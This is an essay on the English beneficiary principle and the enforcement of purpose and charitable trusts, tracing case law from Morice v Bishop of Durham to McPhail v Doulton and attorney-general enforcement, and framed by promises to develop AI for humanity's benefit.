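# The beneficiary principle and the enforcement of trusts for purposes, from Morice v Bishop of Durham to AI held for humanity

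## The rule that someone must be able to enforce a trust

A trust is an arrangement in which one person holds property and the law obliges that person to use it for other people or for a purpose. Under the beneficiary principle, a rule of English law that many other common-law systems inherited, a trust is void unless it has beneficiaries for whom a court can enforce it. Charitable trusts are the main exception. The principle goes back to *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, which Sir William Grant decided in the High Court of Chancery in 1804 and Lord Eldon affirmed on appeal in 1805. Most disputes since then have concerned wills, but the principle also bears on more recent promises to develop artificial intelligence for humanity's benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, both rely for part of their governance on bodies whose stated job is to see that the company serves humanity.

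### The gift to the bishop

Ann Cracherode was 79 and had no children when she inherited the land and most of the fortune of her brother Clayton, a collector and benefactor of the British Museum. A day or two after his death, the Bishop of Durham, Shute Barrington, introduced himself to her. As Binnington recounts in *From Bishops To Blessings*, he told her that he had known Clayton's mind well and would help her distribute the estate as Clayton would have wanted. At a later meeting he insisted that she make him her sole executor and leave him the residue, whatever remained after debts and specific gifts, and he wanted her answer that day. He would take the money only as a trust, not for himself. She agreed, and her will of April 1801 left him the residue, some £30,000, to spend on the "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of.

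She died in 1802 and her next of kin went to Chancery, the court that supervised trusts. One of them was her cousin William Morice, who had already received £16,000 under the will. They asked the court to uphold the rest of the will and to declare the gift of the residue void.

Cracherode was the settlor, the person who creates a trust by giving property on its terms. The bishop was the trustee. A trustee owes fiduciary duties, which are duties to act loyally and carefully for someone else or for a stated purpose. A beneficiary is a person for whom the trustee holds the property and who can sue him over it. The will named no beneficiary. Morice had standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court, to attack the gift because he would take a share of the money if it failed. That gave him no reason to want the bishop to carry it out.

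A beneficiary has strong rights. Swadling explains in *Trusts and Ownership* that a trustee is accountable to the beneficiaries because he holds property on trust, whether or not he has done anything wrong, and must always have his accounts ready. If he misuses the property, a court can order him to pay. If he swaps it for something else in breach of trust, the beneficiaries can claim the substitute. Adult beneficiaries who are together entitled to everything can end the trust and take the property, though while it lasts they cannot tell the trustee how to use his powers. All of these rights depend on there being someone who can start proceedings.

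### Grant's reasoning

Both sides accepted that the bishop was a trustee. The will used the word, and he had formally disclaimed any personal benefit. The remaining question was whom, or what, he was a trustee for.

Grant, who as Master of the Rolls was the senior Chancery judge below the Lord Chancellor, began from the court's control over trustees. Every trust had to be subject to that control, because "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership, and not trust". If the bishop could spend the money on anything he liked, and no court could call him to account, the money would simply be his. But the will had plainly not made it his, so the court had to be able to control him. A court controls a trustee by ordering him to perform the trust for somebody, so Grant held, in a sentence courts have quoted ever since, that "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree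 performance." Where a will clearly creates a trust but gives it no definite object, the settlor has failed to dispose of the property, and the trustee holds it on what lawyers call a resulting trust for the people who would have inherited it had she left no instructions. The bishop therefore held the £30,000 for the next of kin.

Grant made an exception for charity, so the outcome depended on whether "benevolence and liberality" meant charity. Counsel for the next of kin told the High Court of Chancery that "benevolence" perhaps could, but "liberality" could not. He argued that people had once counted combats of gladiators and wild beasts as objects of liberality, and might now count a public exhibition of pictures. Counsel on the other side answered that the court had upheld vaguer gifts, such as one to the poor in general, which it applied to the upkeep of forty poor boys at Christ's Hospital,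 a charity school.

The next of kin won in *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*. Grant held that charity in law meant the purposes listed in a statute of 1601 and others close to them in spirit. Benevolence and liberality covered other purposes too. The bishop might well have given all the money to hospitals, but the will did not oblige him to, and the court could enforce only what the will required.

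Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, reached the same result by slightly different reasoning. A court must be able to review how trustees run a trust, correct them if they run it badly and run it itself if they die, and it could do none of these things when the objects were so indefinite. He took the principle from *Brown v Yeall*, an earlier case about a will that paid for the distribution of books, though he doubted that the earlier court had applied it well. He would have been inclined to uphold that gift as charitable, because it aimed at the happiness of mankind through the spread of religious and virtuous learning. In his view, a gift that used a recognised charitable method did not fail because its aim was as wide as the happiness of mankind.

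### No enforcer, no clear purpose, no end

Lawyers cite *Morice* against purpose trusts in general, meaning trusts set up to carry out a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. But such trusts can fail for different reasons, and correcting one defect does not fix another.

Suppose Cracherode had told the bishop to hang her brother's portrait in a named room for ten years. The purpose is clear, since a judge could easily tell whether the portrait was on the wall, and ten years is not long. But nobody has a right to have it hung there. *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, by the International Tax Planning Association, warns that trustees of a private purpose trust could keep the property for themselves, because no one would have standing to complain.

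A trust for a purpose can also fail because the purpose is too vague, even if someone is available to enforce it. In *Chichester Diocesan Foundation v Simpson and others* (1944), a man had directed his executors in his will to give the residue of his estate to "charitable or benevolent objects in England" of their choosing. The gift failed in the House of Lords because the word "benevolent" let the executors go outside charity without setting a boundary that a court could police, in effect leaving them to make his will for him. Appointing someone to sue the executors would not have helped, since the judge would still not have known what to order. The ITPA notes that even in the rare cases where English courts allow a trust without a beneficiary, they require a purpose certain enough to control.

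The law also limits how long anyone can tie up property, and it gives private purpose trusts less time than most trusts. According to *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales* (Brown and Iwobi, 2025), a 2009 statute allows most English trusts 125 years but leaves non-charitable purpose trusts under the older common-law limit, which is the lifetime of someone living when the trust begins plus 21 years. Beneficiaries die or agree to wind a trust up, but a purpose can go on for ever. A private purpose trust that was meant to last for ever would fail even if its purpose were clear and its enforcer diligent.

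Courts have not always distinguished these. Forsyth (1959), in a case note on *Leahy v. Attorney-General for New South Wales*, describes a 1931 House of Lords decision on a gift to maintain and improve a Theosophical lodge in Folkestone. The judges struck down the gift only because it tied up property for too long. Forsyth objects that the gift had no human beneficiary and was not charitable, so it had already failed under *Morice* before the question of time arose. That seems right. But he then calls the *Morice* fault "uncertainty", although the gift's purpose was fairly clear and the fault was that nobody had a right to the improvements.

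### Was *Morice* about enforcement or certainty?

The confusion starts with Morice v Bishop of Durham itself, where Lord Eldon's stated ground was that the object was "too indefinite". Binnington describes Morice's claim as one that the gift was void for uncertainty. Pearce and Stevens go further in their textbook, which Chiok cites in *Do proponents of the human beneficiary principle misunderstand the fundamental principles of the trust concept?* They suggest that the cases on the beneficiary principle can be re-read as cases about uncertain purposes. On that view, there is no separate rule about beneficiaries, only a rule that a trust must be clear.

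Forsyth takes the opposite view, that the rule exists because someone must be able to enforce the trust. Later English judges have mostly agreed with him. Chiok cites *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952), where uncertainty was only a secondary ground for striking down a trust for good understanding between nations, and *Re Endacott* (1960), where the Court of Appeal stated the need for beneficiaries as a principle in its own right.

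The facts of *Morice* cannot settle the argument, because the gift to the bishop was uncertain and also had nobody to enforce it. Uncertainty better explains the decision, since the two sides fought over the meaning of two words, and a gift to "charity" would have been valid even though it too named no beneficiaries. But Grant wanted certainty so that a court could control the trust, and his sentence about "somebody" went further than he needed to defeat the bishop's gift. Later courts built the beneficiary principle on that sentence. The two readings give different results for the portrait, which is valid if only clarity matters and void if someone must have a right to performance.

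### Why a beneficiary and not just an enforcer

Grant's sentence requires a person who can obtain an order but, as the trusts scholar Ben McFarlane has pointed out, does not clearly require that person to benefit. In 2001 another trusts scholar, David Hayton, argued that the essential requirement is accountability to someone, so a person appointed to enforce the trust might do as well as a beneficiary.

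One argument for the rule is that every duty needs a matching right. The judge in *Re Astor* held that a trustee has no obligation unless somebody else has the corresponding right, and Lord Justice Millett similarly said in *Armitage v Nurse* (1998) that there is no trust if the beneficiaries have no enforceable rights. The legal theorist J. W. Harris had already disputed this in 1971, arguing that a rule can impose a duty without giving anyone a matching right. He pointed to discretionary trusts, in which the trustees choose who in a group receives money, so no member can demand a payment. Chiok replies that Harris's definition is too broad to be useful and that charity entered trust law by historical accident. This reply explains why charity is unusual, but it does not refute Harris's main point, because charity trustees owe enforceable duties. Brown and Iwobi likewise observe that the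 attorney general's role shows that enforcement need not come from a beneficiary's right.

Another argument is that someone must own the benefit of property. The ITPA regards this as hard to maintain since the House of Lords decided *McPhail v Doulton* in 1970. After that decision, a person whom the trustees may choose to pay, but don't have to, can sue without owning any share in the fund.

The practical argument is stronger. Beneficiaries watch trustees closely because the money is theirs, and an appointed enforcer has no such motive. Chiok adds the trusts scholar James Penner's objection that if the enforcer neglects the job, someone must enforce the enforcer's duty, and so on without end. This is a reason to doubt how well enforcers will work, but it does not prove that a trust with an enforcer is impossible, and several jurisdictions allow such trusts by statute.

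### Lord Simonds's restatement

The best-known modern statement of the rule comes from a case about a gift to nuns. An Australian grazier left a property called Elmslea on trust for "such Order of Nuns of the Catholic Church or the Christian Brothers" as his executors should select. Some orders are contemplative, devoted to private prayer, which the law did not accept as charitable. The trustees wanted to remain free to choose a contemplative order, so they argued that the gift was to the individual nuns. The case went from a trial judge to the High Court of Australia and then to the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for such cases.

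The Privy Council did not accept that. The will gave land to an order as such, and its members might be very numerous and scattered over the world. The grazier had evidently meant to support a continuing society and its work, which was a purpose. Viscount Simonds explained in *Leahy v Attorney-General of New South Wales* (1959) that a trust had to be for persons or for charity, because "a purpose or object cannot sue". A New South Wales statute saved the gift, but only by confining it to orders whose work was charitable.

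The decision was stricter than its own reasoning required. Forsyth explains that courts had previously come close to allowing trusts for the purposes of clubs and societies, and that there was a logical basis for doing so, because any member could go to court to stop a misuse of the funds. The Privy Council refused to take that step. Lord Simonds objected that no one could enforce such a trust, but the members could have done so.

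Charitable trusts are an exception to the rule because the attorney general can sue on behalf of the Crown where no private person has a right to. *The Attorney General's Role In Relation To Charities* states that the attorney general "represents the beneficial interest". A charitable gift also does not fail for being too general, since the Crown or the court can decide how to apply the money.

A promise to hold something for humanity raises Grant's difficulty because it is unclear who could sue to enforce it. If the promise is for a purpose, the good of humanity, that purpose cannot bring a claim any more than benevolence or liberality could. If it is for people, the beneficiaries are everyone alive and perhaps everyone yet to be born, and none of them has an obvious right to speak for the rest.

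## Private trusts for purposes, and humanity as a class of beneficiaries

Viscount Astor, whose family owned the London newspaper *The Observer*, put the paper into a trust in 1945. Its profits were to support several purposes. Wilde's *Re Denley* (2023), an article about a later case, lists them as good relations between nations and peoples, the independence and standards of newspapers, publishing, and help for people associated with the press. A case about the trust reached court in 1952, though nobody had misused any money. *Newspaper Trusts* (1952), in The Spectator, calls it a "purely friendly action" meant to settle doubts about the trust while its main founder was alive.

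In *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts*, Mr Justice Roxburgh struck down the part of the trust that distributed the profits. Morris (2020) explains in *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On* that he had two grounds. The first was the beneficiary principle, since the deed gave no nation, newspaper or reader a right to enforce the trust. The second was uncertainty. A judge who had to promote good relations between nations might have chosen student exchanges or a campaign for disarmament, and the deed gave no basis for choosing between them.

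The Spectator mentioned only the uncertainty and was too hopeful in thinking the defect "can easily be put right", because tighter wording would not have given anyone a right to sue. George Bernard Shaw, for example, left money in his will for research into a revised English alphabet of 40 letters. This purpose was much more definite than Astor's, but the trust still failed in 1957 because it was not charitable and had no beneficiaries. The alphabet project was funded only because the parties settled the lawsuit.

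### Graves, horses and a useful memorial

English courts allow a few private trusts that nobody can fully enforce. Wilde lists trusts for monuments, for animals and probably for religious rituals. Lawyers call them trusts of imperfect obligation, because the trustee has a duty but no beneficiary can enforce it.

In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), a man had left £50 a year for the upkeep of his favourite black mare. The court upheld the gift because the person entitled to the residue of the estate could complain if the trustee spent the money on something else. This enforcement is weak. Morris cites an objection by the trusts scholar L. McKay that such a person gains if the horse gets nothing. He therefore has good reason to stop the trustee from stealing the money, but no reason to make him spend it on the horse.

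A court used the same device in 1934 to uphold a trust for the promotion of fox-hunting, with Trinity Hall, a Cambridge college, as the party that could object. James Penner, whom Morris quotes, protests that any purpose trust could be valid on this basis. He is right, since somebody would always take the money if a trust failed. By that reasoning, William Morice could have enforced the trust against the Bishop of Durham, and the gift in *Morice* need not have failed for lack of someone to enforce it.

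In *Re Endacott, decd.; Corpe v Endacott* (1959, reported in 1960), the Court of Appeal refused to extend the exceptions. Albert Endacott, a Devon man, had left the rest of his estate to North Tawton parish council "for the purpose of providing some useful memorial to myself". The council argued first that these words only explained why he had made the gift, so the money was the council's own. If the words did create a trust, it argued, the trust was a public one that a court could control, and so belonged with the tolerated exceptions. Failing that, it argued that the trust was charitable. Counsel for the attorney general supported this last argument, reading the gift as one for the inhabitants of North Tawton.

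Lord Evershed, the Master of the Rolls, rejected these arguments. He held that Endacott had meant to bind the council. Endacott wanted a useful memorial to himself, but it did not have to be useful to the people of North Tawton. Upholding the gift would have taken the court "appreciably" beyond the decided cases. A trust that was not charitable, Lord Evershed said, "must have ascertained or ascertainable beneficiaries". Lord Justice Harman called the existing exceptions "troublesome, anomalous and aberrant". The courts have kept them for the sake of precedent, but a new purpose cannot be added by analogy, however worthy it is.

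### The sports ground in *Re Denley*

Nine years later a High Court judge upheld a trust that looked very like a purpose trust. In 1936 H.H. Martyn & Co, a Cheltenham firm, had put land on trust by deed as a sports ground, mainly for its several hundred employees and secondarily for anyone else the trustees chose to admit. The deed kept within the legal limit on duration and provided that the land would go to a hospital if the employees no longer wanted it.

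Mr Justice Goff held in *Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969) that the trust was valid. He reasoned that purpose trusts failed for lack of a beneficiary, not because they were for purposes, so the rule applied only to purposes that were "abstract or impersonal". If carrying out a purpose would directly or indirectly benefit people whom the court could identify, those people could sue. The court could stop the trustees from misusing the land and order them to let the employees in. Goff excluded cases where the benefit was "so indirect or intangible" that nobody had standing, but he did not define that limit.

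Many lawyers treat *Re Denley* as a new exception to the beneficiary principle. On this reading, the employees owned no interest in the land but could enforce the purpose because they benefited from it. Morris accepts this reading and thinks Goff got the case wrong, because only someone with a beneficial interest should be able to enforce a trust. He adds that the employees had almost no money at stake, but this point seems weak. People who play football on a field every Saturday have a good reason to defend it, and a better one than the heir had for feeding the mare.

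Wilde argues instead that the case changed little, because the employees were ordinary beneficiaries. English courts often treat a gift "for" some purpose as a gift to the person it helps. In *Re Osoba* (1979), for example, money for a daughter's training up to university grade belonged to her outright, even though her education was over. A settlor can also limit what a beneficiary gets; one left income only for his brother's maintenance. On this view, the employees were beneficiaries whose benefit was permission to use a field. Goff tested whether the class of employees was certain enough, which makes sense if the trust was for them.

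The choice of reading can affect people's rights. Suppose a will leaves £1 million on trust solely to buy shares in a particular bank for a couple who would rather have the cash. If they are beneficiaries, they can end the trust and take the money, but if they can only enforce a purpose, they have to accept the shares. They might also lose the right to compensation for a breach, or to recover property the trustees had given away. Wilde concludes that the purpose reading reduces people's rights under trusts that are already valid, and does not rescue trusts that would otherwise be void.

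Wilde has the better explanation of the decision, though he concedes that Goff wrote as if he were dealing with a purpose trust. Goff's remarks about indirect benefit are harder to reconcile with that explanation, and they went further than he needed, since the employees benefited directly. If the remarks covered anyone who happened to gain, a schoolmaster could enforce a trust to send a boy to his school, an idea Lord Cottenham had rejected in the House of Lords in 1838. Wilde thinks Goff meant only people whom the trust was designed to benefit, such as the members of a club. On either reading, those people must form a class the court can identify.

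### *McPhail v Doulton* and the end of the complete list

A dispute over a staff fund raised the question of how precisely a trust must define such a class. In 1941 Bertram Baden set up a fund for current and former employees of Matthew Hall & Co, an engineering company, and their relatives and dependants. The trustees could decide who received money and how much. After Baden died in 1960, his executors claimed that the deed was void and the money belonged to his estate.

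The law then distinguished between a trust, which obliges trustees to distribute money, and a power, which allows them to. A power was valid if one could tell whether any given person was in the class, but a trust needed a complete list of its members, on the theory that the court would have to divide the money equally if the trustees failed to act. Nobody could list every relative of every past employee. In *McPhail v Doulton*, also known as *Re Baden's Deed Trusts (No 1)* (decided in 1970 but usually cited by its 1971 report), the House of Lords agreed that Baden had created a trust, so it would fail unless they changed the test.

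The House of Lords changed the rule by three to two. In the passages that *Extracts from the speeches of Lord Hodson (dissenting) and Lord Wilberforce* (2009) reproduces, Lord Wilberforce asked how a competent trustee would do the job. Such a trustee would look at the kinds of people in the class, find out what they needed, set priorities and choose. A list of names would be of little use to him. Equal division was "surely the last thing the settlor ever intended", and would probably give everyone too little to be useful. If the trustees did nothing, the court could appoint new ones, ask representatives of the class to propose a scheme, or order a distribution itself. So a trust of this kind is valid if one can say with certainty whether any given individual is a member of the class.

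Lord Hodson dissented, relying on Lord Eldon's judgment in *Morice*. Trustees can choose between deserving people without giving reasons, but a court must act on some principle. He thought a judge could not choose for the trustees if the deed supplied no principle. Wilberforce's answer works well for a staff fund, where need and length of service are obvious considerations, but less well for a class whose members have nothing in particular in common.

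Wilberforce saw that difficulty. He distinguished unclear words, which make a trust void, from difficulty in tracing beneficiaries, which a court can resolve. He added that the words might be clear but the definition of beneficiaries "so hopelessly wide" that they did not form "anything like a class", which would make the trust administratively unworkable. He hesitated to give an example, but suggested "all the residents of Greater London".

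### Two and a half million inhabitants

In the mid-1980s, West Yorkshire's county council was facing abolition and tried to put money on trust for the county's inhabitants. The court applied Wilberforce's remark in *R v District Auditor, ex parte West Yorkshire Metropolitan County Council* (1986). Lord Justice Lloyd was prepared to assume that the class was clear enough, though he saw room for argument over who counted as an "inhabitant". But he held that the trust was "quite simply unworkable" because it had about two and a half million potential beneficiaries.

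Lloyd's objection to the size of the class is open to challenge. *Re thinking administrative unworkability in discretionary trusts* proposes recasting the doctrine as a question of economic viability, in the light of modern information technology. Trustees who can take applications and send payments online can deal with far more people than trustees could in 1986. Even with that technology, West Yorkshire's trustees would not have known whether to prefer a pensioner in Leeds to a student in Bradford, because they had no standard for choosing, a problem that a large class makes worse but does not cause.

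A gift to a large population that would be void as a private trust can sometimes be upheld as a charitable one. In a will made in 2003, Sister Joseph Harding left her estate of nearly £870,000 to the Roman Catholic Diocese of Westminster in trust for the black community of four London boroughs. In the High Court case *Gibbs v Harding & Ors* (2007), all sides agreed that a private trust for so large a class would be void. Mr Justice Lewison upheld the gift as a charitable trust, because courts read a gift to the people of a place, with no stated purpose, as limited to charitable purposes. Her relatives argued that nobody could say exactly who belonged to the "Black community", but Lewison held that a charitable trust does not need to define its beneficiaries with the certainty required of a private trust. By statute, the gift took effect without the reference to colour.

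### A fund for all humanity

Suppose a donor gives trustees £1 billion under a deed that requires them to "hold this fund for the benefit of all humanity".

If the deed is read as a trust for persons, its class of beneficiaries is clear. Trustees can tell whether an applicant is human more easily than they can tell whether someone is a dependant of a former employee of Matthew Hall. Equal shares would be only about 12 pence each, but since *McPhail* the trustees would not have to divide the fund equally. The trust fails because it is unworkable. Humanity is more than 3,000 times as numerous as the inhabitants of West Yorkshire. Even a court that ignored the numbers would have no basis for deciding whether the trustees should vaccinate children, build sea walls or fund physics research.

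The deed would be valid if the donor turned the duty into a power, because the trustees would no longer be obliged to give humanity anything. In *Re Hay's Settlement Trusts* (1981), Sir Robert Megarry accepted that trustees could have a power to benefit almost anyone in the world. But a court does not normally make trustees use a power, and Lord Hodson pointed out that in practice only the person who takes the money in default can object if the trustees misuse the power.

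A lawyer might next rewrite the deed to resemble the one in *Re Denley*, with the fund paying for medical research and everyone entitled to use the results. Each person's benefit would be remote and might be too "indirect or intangible" to give anyone standing. The size of the class is a more certain obstacle. Wilde notes that people who enforce such a trust must satisfy the same test of certainty as beneficiaries, and that a court has said the test includes workability. In *Re Lipinski's Will Trusts* (1976), Mr Justice Oliver upheld a gift for a Jewish youth club's building in Hull, but thought that one for "the whole Jewish community in Hull" would have failed for lack of an ascertainable class. On that reasoning, a judge would be very unlikely to accept the human race as an ascertainable class.

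Choosing a smaller group to stand in for humanity creates a different problem, because the group may not have to use the money for humanity. If the donor gives the money to an association that campaigns for humanity, English law usually treats its members as the beneficiaries, bound by the association's rules. They can change those rules or agree to share out the money. Wilde describes a group that campaigned for a ban on performing animals and had shrunk to one surviving member. In 2008 the High Court held that she was entitled to its land and investments, worth over £2 million. She wanted to give the property to an animal charity but was not obliged to do so.

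That leaves the deed as a trust for a bare purpose, the good of humanity. It has the same defects as the trust in *Re Astor*, and its object is even wider. Nobody has a right to enforce it, and the purpose is too vague for a judge to carry out. It also falls outside the recognised exceptions, such as trusts to maintain a grave or a horse, and *Re Endacott* prevents a court from adding it to them. A private trust for a clearer purpose, such as the eradication of malaria, would still fail, as the trust for Shaw's alphabet did.

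The donor's lawyer would therefore try to make the trust charitable, because a charitable trust can benefit a large and indefinite public and the attorney general can sue to enforce it. *Gibbs v Harding* suggests that a court would try to uphold the gift, since English judges have upheld even a gift to "my country England". But those cases concern the people of a particular place, and a judge might not extend them to the whole world. A careful lawyer would add the words "for exclusively charitable purposes", but the trust could then not pursue any aim the law does not accept as charitable.

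A donor who wanted to keep such an aim would need a statute that allowed private purpose trusts and provided someone to enforce them. Scotland passed one in 2024, but England has not. Brown and Iwobi report that the Law Commission's plan to review the subject, announced in 2017, is on hold.

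## Charitable purposes and the attorney general's power to enforce them

A donor who wants the attorney general to be able to enforce a trust must choose a purpose the law accepts as charitable. The legal meaning of "charitable" is broader than the everyday meaning in some respects and narrower in others. It includes paying off the national debt, for example, but not benevolence in general.

### What counts as charity

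The statute of 1601 that Grant relied on in *Morice* was aimed at the misuse of charitable gifts. Its preamble listed the purposes of such gifts, including the relief of the old and the poor, schools, the care of wounded soldiers, the repair of bridges and highways, and help for poor people with their taxes. The courts used this list as a definition of charity, although Parliament had not offered it as one, and added new purposes by analogy.

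In *Pemsel* (1891), a tax case about a trust for Moravian missions, Lord Macnaghten sorted charitable purposes under four heads: the relief of poverty, the advancement of education, the advancement of religion, and other purposes beneficial to the community. Surrogate Foley, a New York probate judge, repeated them in *In re the Estate of Carpenter* (1937). England now has a statutory list of thirteen purposes, which still allows others by analogy. Section 28 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the American Law Institute's summary of American law, keeps the four heads and adds the promotion of health and governmental or municipal purposes.

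In England, a purpose falls under the head of "other purposes" only if it benefits the community in a way that resembles the purposes on the 1601 list. American courts have often stated the test more loosely. The California Supreme Court, for instance, has described charitable aims as those of "religious, educational, political or general social interest to mankind".

A charitable purpose must also benefit the public, meaning the community or a section of it. In *Oppenheim v Tobacco Securities Trust Co Ltd* (1951), the House of Lords held that a trust to educate the children of a tobacco group's employees failed this test. The group employed more than 110,000 people, but a shared employer did not make them a section of the public, although the inhabitants of a small village would have qualified.

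Political purposes are a more awkward limit on what counts as charitable. A Warwickshire vicar who died in 1897 left a village club and reading room for "the furtherance of Conservative principles" and for mental improvement. As The Philanthropist's *Charitable Causes, Political Causes and Involvement* (1980) recounts, Mr Justice Stirling held that this was charitable. Later English judges have been stricter. They refuse charitable status to a trust whose main purpose is to support a party or change the law, on the ground that a court cannot judge whether the change would be good for the public. A charity may still campaign if the campaign serves some other, charitable purpose. American law is more willing to treat trusts for law reform as charitable, but not trusts for parties. A fund for humanity that existed to secure a new treaty would therefore be more likely to qualify as a charity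 in New York than in London.

### Gifts to a nation and to mankind

Theodore Wynford Smith, who died in 1930, left everything "unto my country England" on a printed will form. His next of kin argued that a gift to a country could be spent on purposes that were not charitable, and the trial judge agreed. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Re Smith. Public Trustee v Smith* (1932), following an 1840s case on a gift for the "benefit and advantage of Great Britain". Smith had named no trustees for the gift, so the Crown was to direct where the money went.

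A gift can also extend to the whole world if its purpose is charitable in itself. John Borthwick Gilchrist left money to advance education and learning "in every part of the world". His next of kin argued that the gift's objects were indefinite and took in the whole habitable globe. In *Whicker v Hume* (1852), the High Court of Chancery upheld the gift without needing to hear from the lawyers defending it.

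Two New York wills mentioned humanity. In one, a testator named Browning set up six annual prizes, for work ranging from medicine and useful inventions to the spreading of the Protestant gospel, and said he wanted to promote the "well-being and happiness of humanity". Surrogate Delehanty upheld the trust because he found each of the six purposes charitable (*In re the Estate of Browning*, New York Surrogate's Court, 1938). One purpose was "peace and international harmony", which is close to an aim of the trust that failed in *Re Astor*.

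Carpenter left about $110,000 to support "highly evolved individuals, with much occult knowledge" who worked to relieve the suffering of humanity. Surrogate Foley struck the trust down. The will mentioned humanity only to describe the people who were to get the money, and no court could have identified those people if the trustee died. Grant had raised the same objection in *Morice*.

The closest decided case to a fund for all humanity is *Bridge Trust Company Ltd v Att Gen* (1996), in the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands. The trustees could pay income to religious, charitable or educational institutions or to any organisation "operating for the public good", and under the deed they were to act for the benefit of mankind in general or any section of it. Chief Justice Harre upheld the trust, reading "public good" in the light of the charitable categories around it. He did not accept that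 an offshore financial centre needed a wider definition of charity to attract investment.

The Cayman Court of Appeal disagreed in *Wahr-Hansen v Bridge Trust Company Ltd* (1997) and distinguished *Re Smith*. The Privy Council also ruled against the trust in *Attorney-General of the Cayman Islands v Even Wahr-Hansen* (2000). An organisation can operate for the public good without being charitable, so the deed let the trustees use the assets for non-charitable purposes, as the word "benevolent" had done in *Chichester*. The facts also suggest why courts dislike such wide words. The trustees had moved most of the assets to a second foundation, which then used them for the settlor, his family and his companies.

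"The benefit of humanity" can therefore be the motive for a charitable purpose or describe its scope, but it fails as the whole purpose in England and in systems that closely follow English law. American courts might be more forgiving, and a New York statute quoted in *Carpenter* prevents indefinite beneficiaries from invalidating gifts to "benevolent" uses. It is still safer to name an activity, as the industrialist Howard Hughes did when he created a medical institute in 1953. Its purpose was to advance scientific knowledge and apply it to "the improvement of the lot of mankind", and nobody seems to have doubted that this was charitable.

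### From the Crown to state officials

English monarchs claimed a duty to protect people who could not protect themselves. This role, known as *parens patriae* (parent of the country), came to include protecting charities. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) dates the enforcement of trusts for community projects to the fifteenth-century Chancery, where the attorney general sued on the Crown's behalf. Sir Richard Scott, a senior English judge, described the modern arrangement in the Court of Appeal's *Stanway v Attorney-General* (2000). Judges supervise charities for the Crown, and the attorney general, who cannot make orders himself, asks the judges for them and tells them where he thinks the public interest lies.

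In England the Charity Commission, which dates from 1853, now handles most of the day-to-day supervision of charities. It keeps the register of charities, opens inquiries, and can suspend or remove trustees without first going to court. The attorney general still appears when a case raises a question of law. In a 2002 High Court case, for example, the commissioners doubted whether a trust was charitable but stayed out of the proceedings, and the attorney general took part as the protector of charity.

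Most American states have no such commission. Their attorneys general took over the Crown's role, and in 1844 the US Supreme Court confirmed that courts could enforce charitable trusts even where no statute authorised it. New Hampshire put the attorney general's powers into a statute in 1943 and other states followed. Most of these officials are elected, so they have reason to favour local interests, and charities are a small part of their work. They can usually authorise a relator, a private person who sues in the public's name. Donors generally cannot sue unless they reserved the right when they made the gift.

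The attorney general often sides with the charity. In both *Browning* and *Carpenter*, New York's attorney general argued for the trust against relatives who would have taken the money if it failed.

### From a report to a court order

Suppose the president of an American medical charity has it sell a laboratory to his own company for half its value.

The state may learn of the sale from the charity's filings. Larger charities file a federal tax return, Form 990, which includes questions about deals with insiders, and many states collect copies. In the survey by Lott and colleagues, with data from 2013–14, 60% of 47 jurisdictions required charities to register. Some states also require advance notice of major events. Of 44 attorney general's offices, charities had to notify 43% about mergers, 36% about asset sales, and only 14% about amendments to their articles, the document that states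 a charity's purpose. The Urban Institute's *State of the Nonprofit Regulatory Environment in Delaware* finds no registration office and no general rule on notice of asset sales in that state's law. If the charity were in Delaware, the attorney general might hear of the sale only because an employee or a reporter complained.

The office would then write to the charity and ask for the contract, the board minutes and any valuation. If the charity refused, the office could subpoena them. Many matters end with letters and a negotiated settlement, in which the president might agree to pay the difference and leave the board. In the survey, 98% of offices said they used correspondence, 88% settlements, and 79% injunctions and other formal litigation. These figures show how many offices use each method at all, not how many cases they use it in. Lott and colleagues suggest that offices prefer to avoid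 litigation partly because a public lawsuit can frighten off donors and so hurt the charity the attorney general is trying to protect.

If talks fail, the attorney general sues. If someone else has already started a case about a charitable trust, the court will normally want him to join it. The Delaware Supreme Court called him "usually a necessary party" in *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952). A judge can stop the sale with an injunction, or undo it after it has happened. The judge can also remove the president and order him to repay the loss to the charity, not to its donors. If the charity was a sham from the start, the attorney general may ask the court to dissolve it and ban its founders from running another.

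A charity's purpose can also fail without any wrongdoing. The court may then redirect the money to a similar purpose under a doctrine called cy-près, from the French for "as near as possible". The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 35, Part IV, Title 12* requires the Court of Chancery to do this when a charitable purpose becomes "indefinite or impossible or impractical of fulfillment".

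Britain's National Fund, whose money was put towards its purpose almost a century after it was given, shows how slow the remedy can be. In the late 1920s an anonymous donor gave about £500,000, which trustees were to invest until it could pay off the whole national debt. Winston Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, accepted the offer, the Law Gazette reports. The debt grew far faster than the fund. The attorney general eventually applied to the High Court, which declared in the *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd* (2022) litigation that the deed had created a valid charitable trust, and then ordered the trustee to hand over the money to reduce the debt. The trustee, which had proposed a different scheme, appealed. According to Radcliffe Chambers' *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Ltd v Attorney General [2023] EWCA Civ 1332* (2023), the appeal failed and the fund, by then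 worth about £550 million, went towards the debt.

### Charities that are corporations

Many large charities are corporations. A corporation owns its property outright, and directors manage it under a charter. The Philanthropist's *The Charitable Corporation* explains that Chancery used to leave supervision of a chartered charity to its "visitors", the people entitled to inspect it, unless they controlled its money. American attorneys general now supervise both charitable trusts and charitable corporations, but the standards of conduct can differ. Delaware's rules are especially important here because the OpenAI nonprofit is a Delaware corporation.

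Howard Hughes set up his medical institute as a Delaware corporation with himself as its sole "Trustee", and he died in 1976 without naming a successor. Two members of an executive committee took control and later rewrote the charter to abolish his office. The attorney general and the administrator of Hughes's estate sued. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), Chancellor Marvel of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the administrator from the case because Hughes had kept no financial interest in the institute and his powers over it had not passed to his estate.

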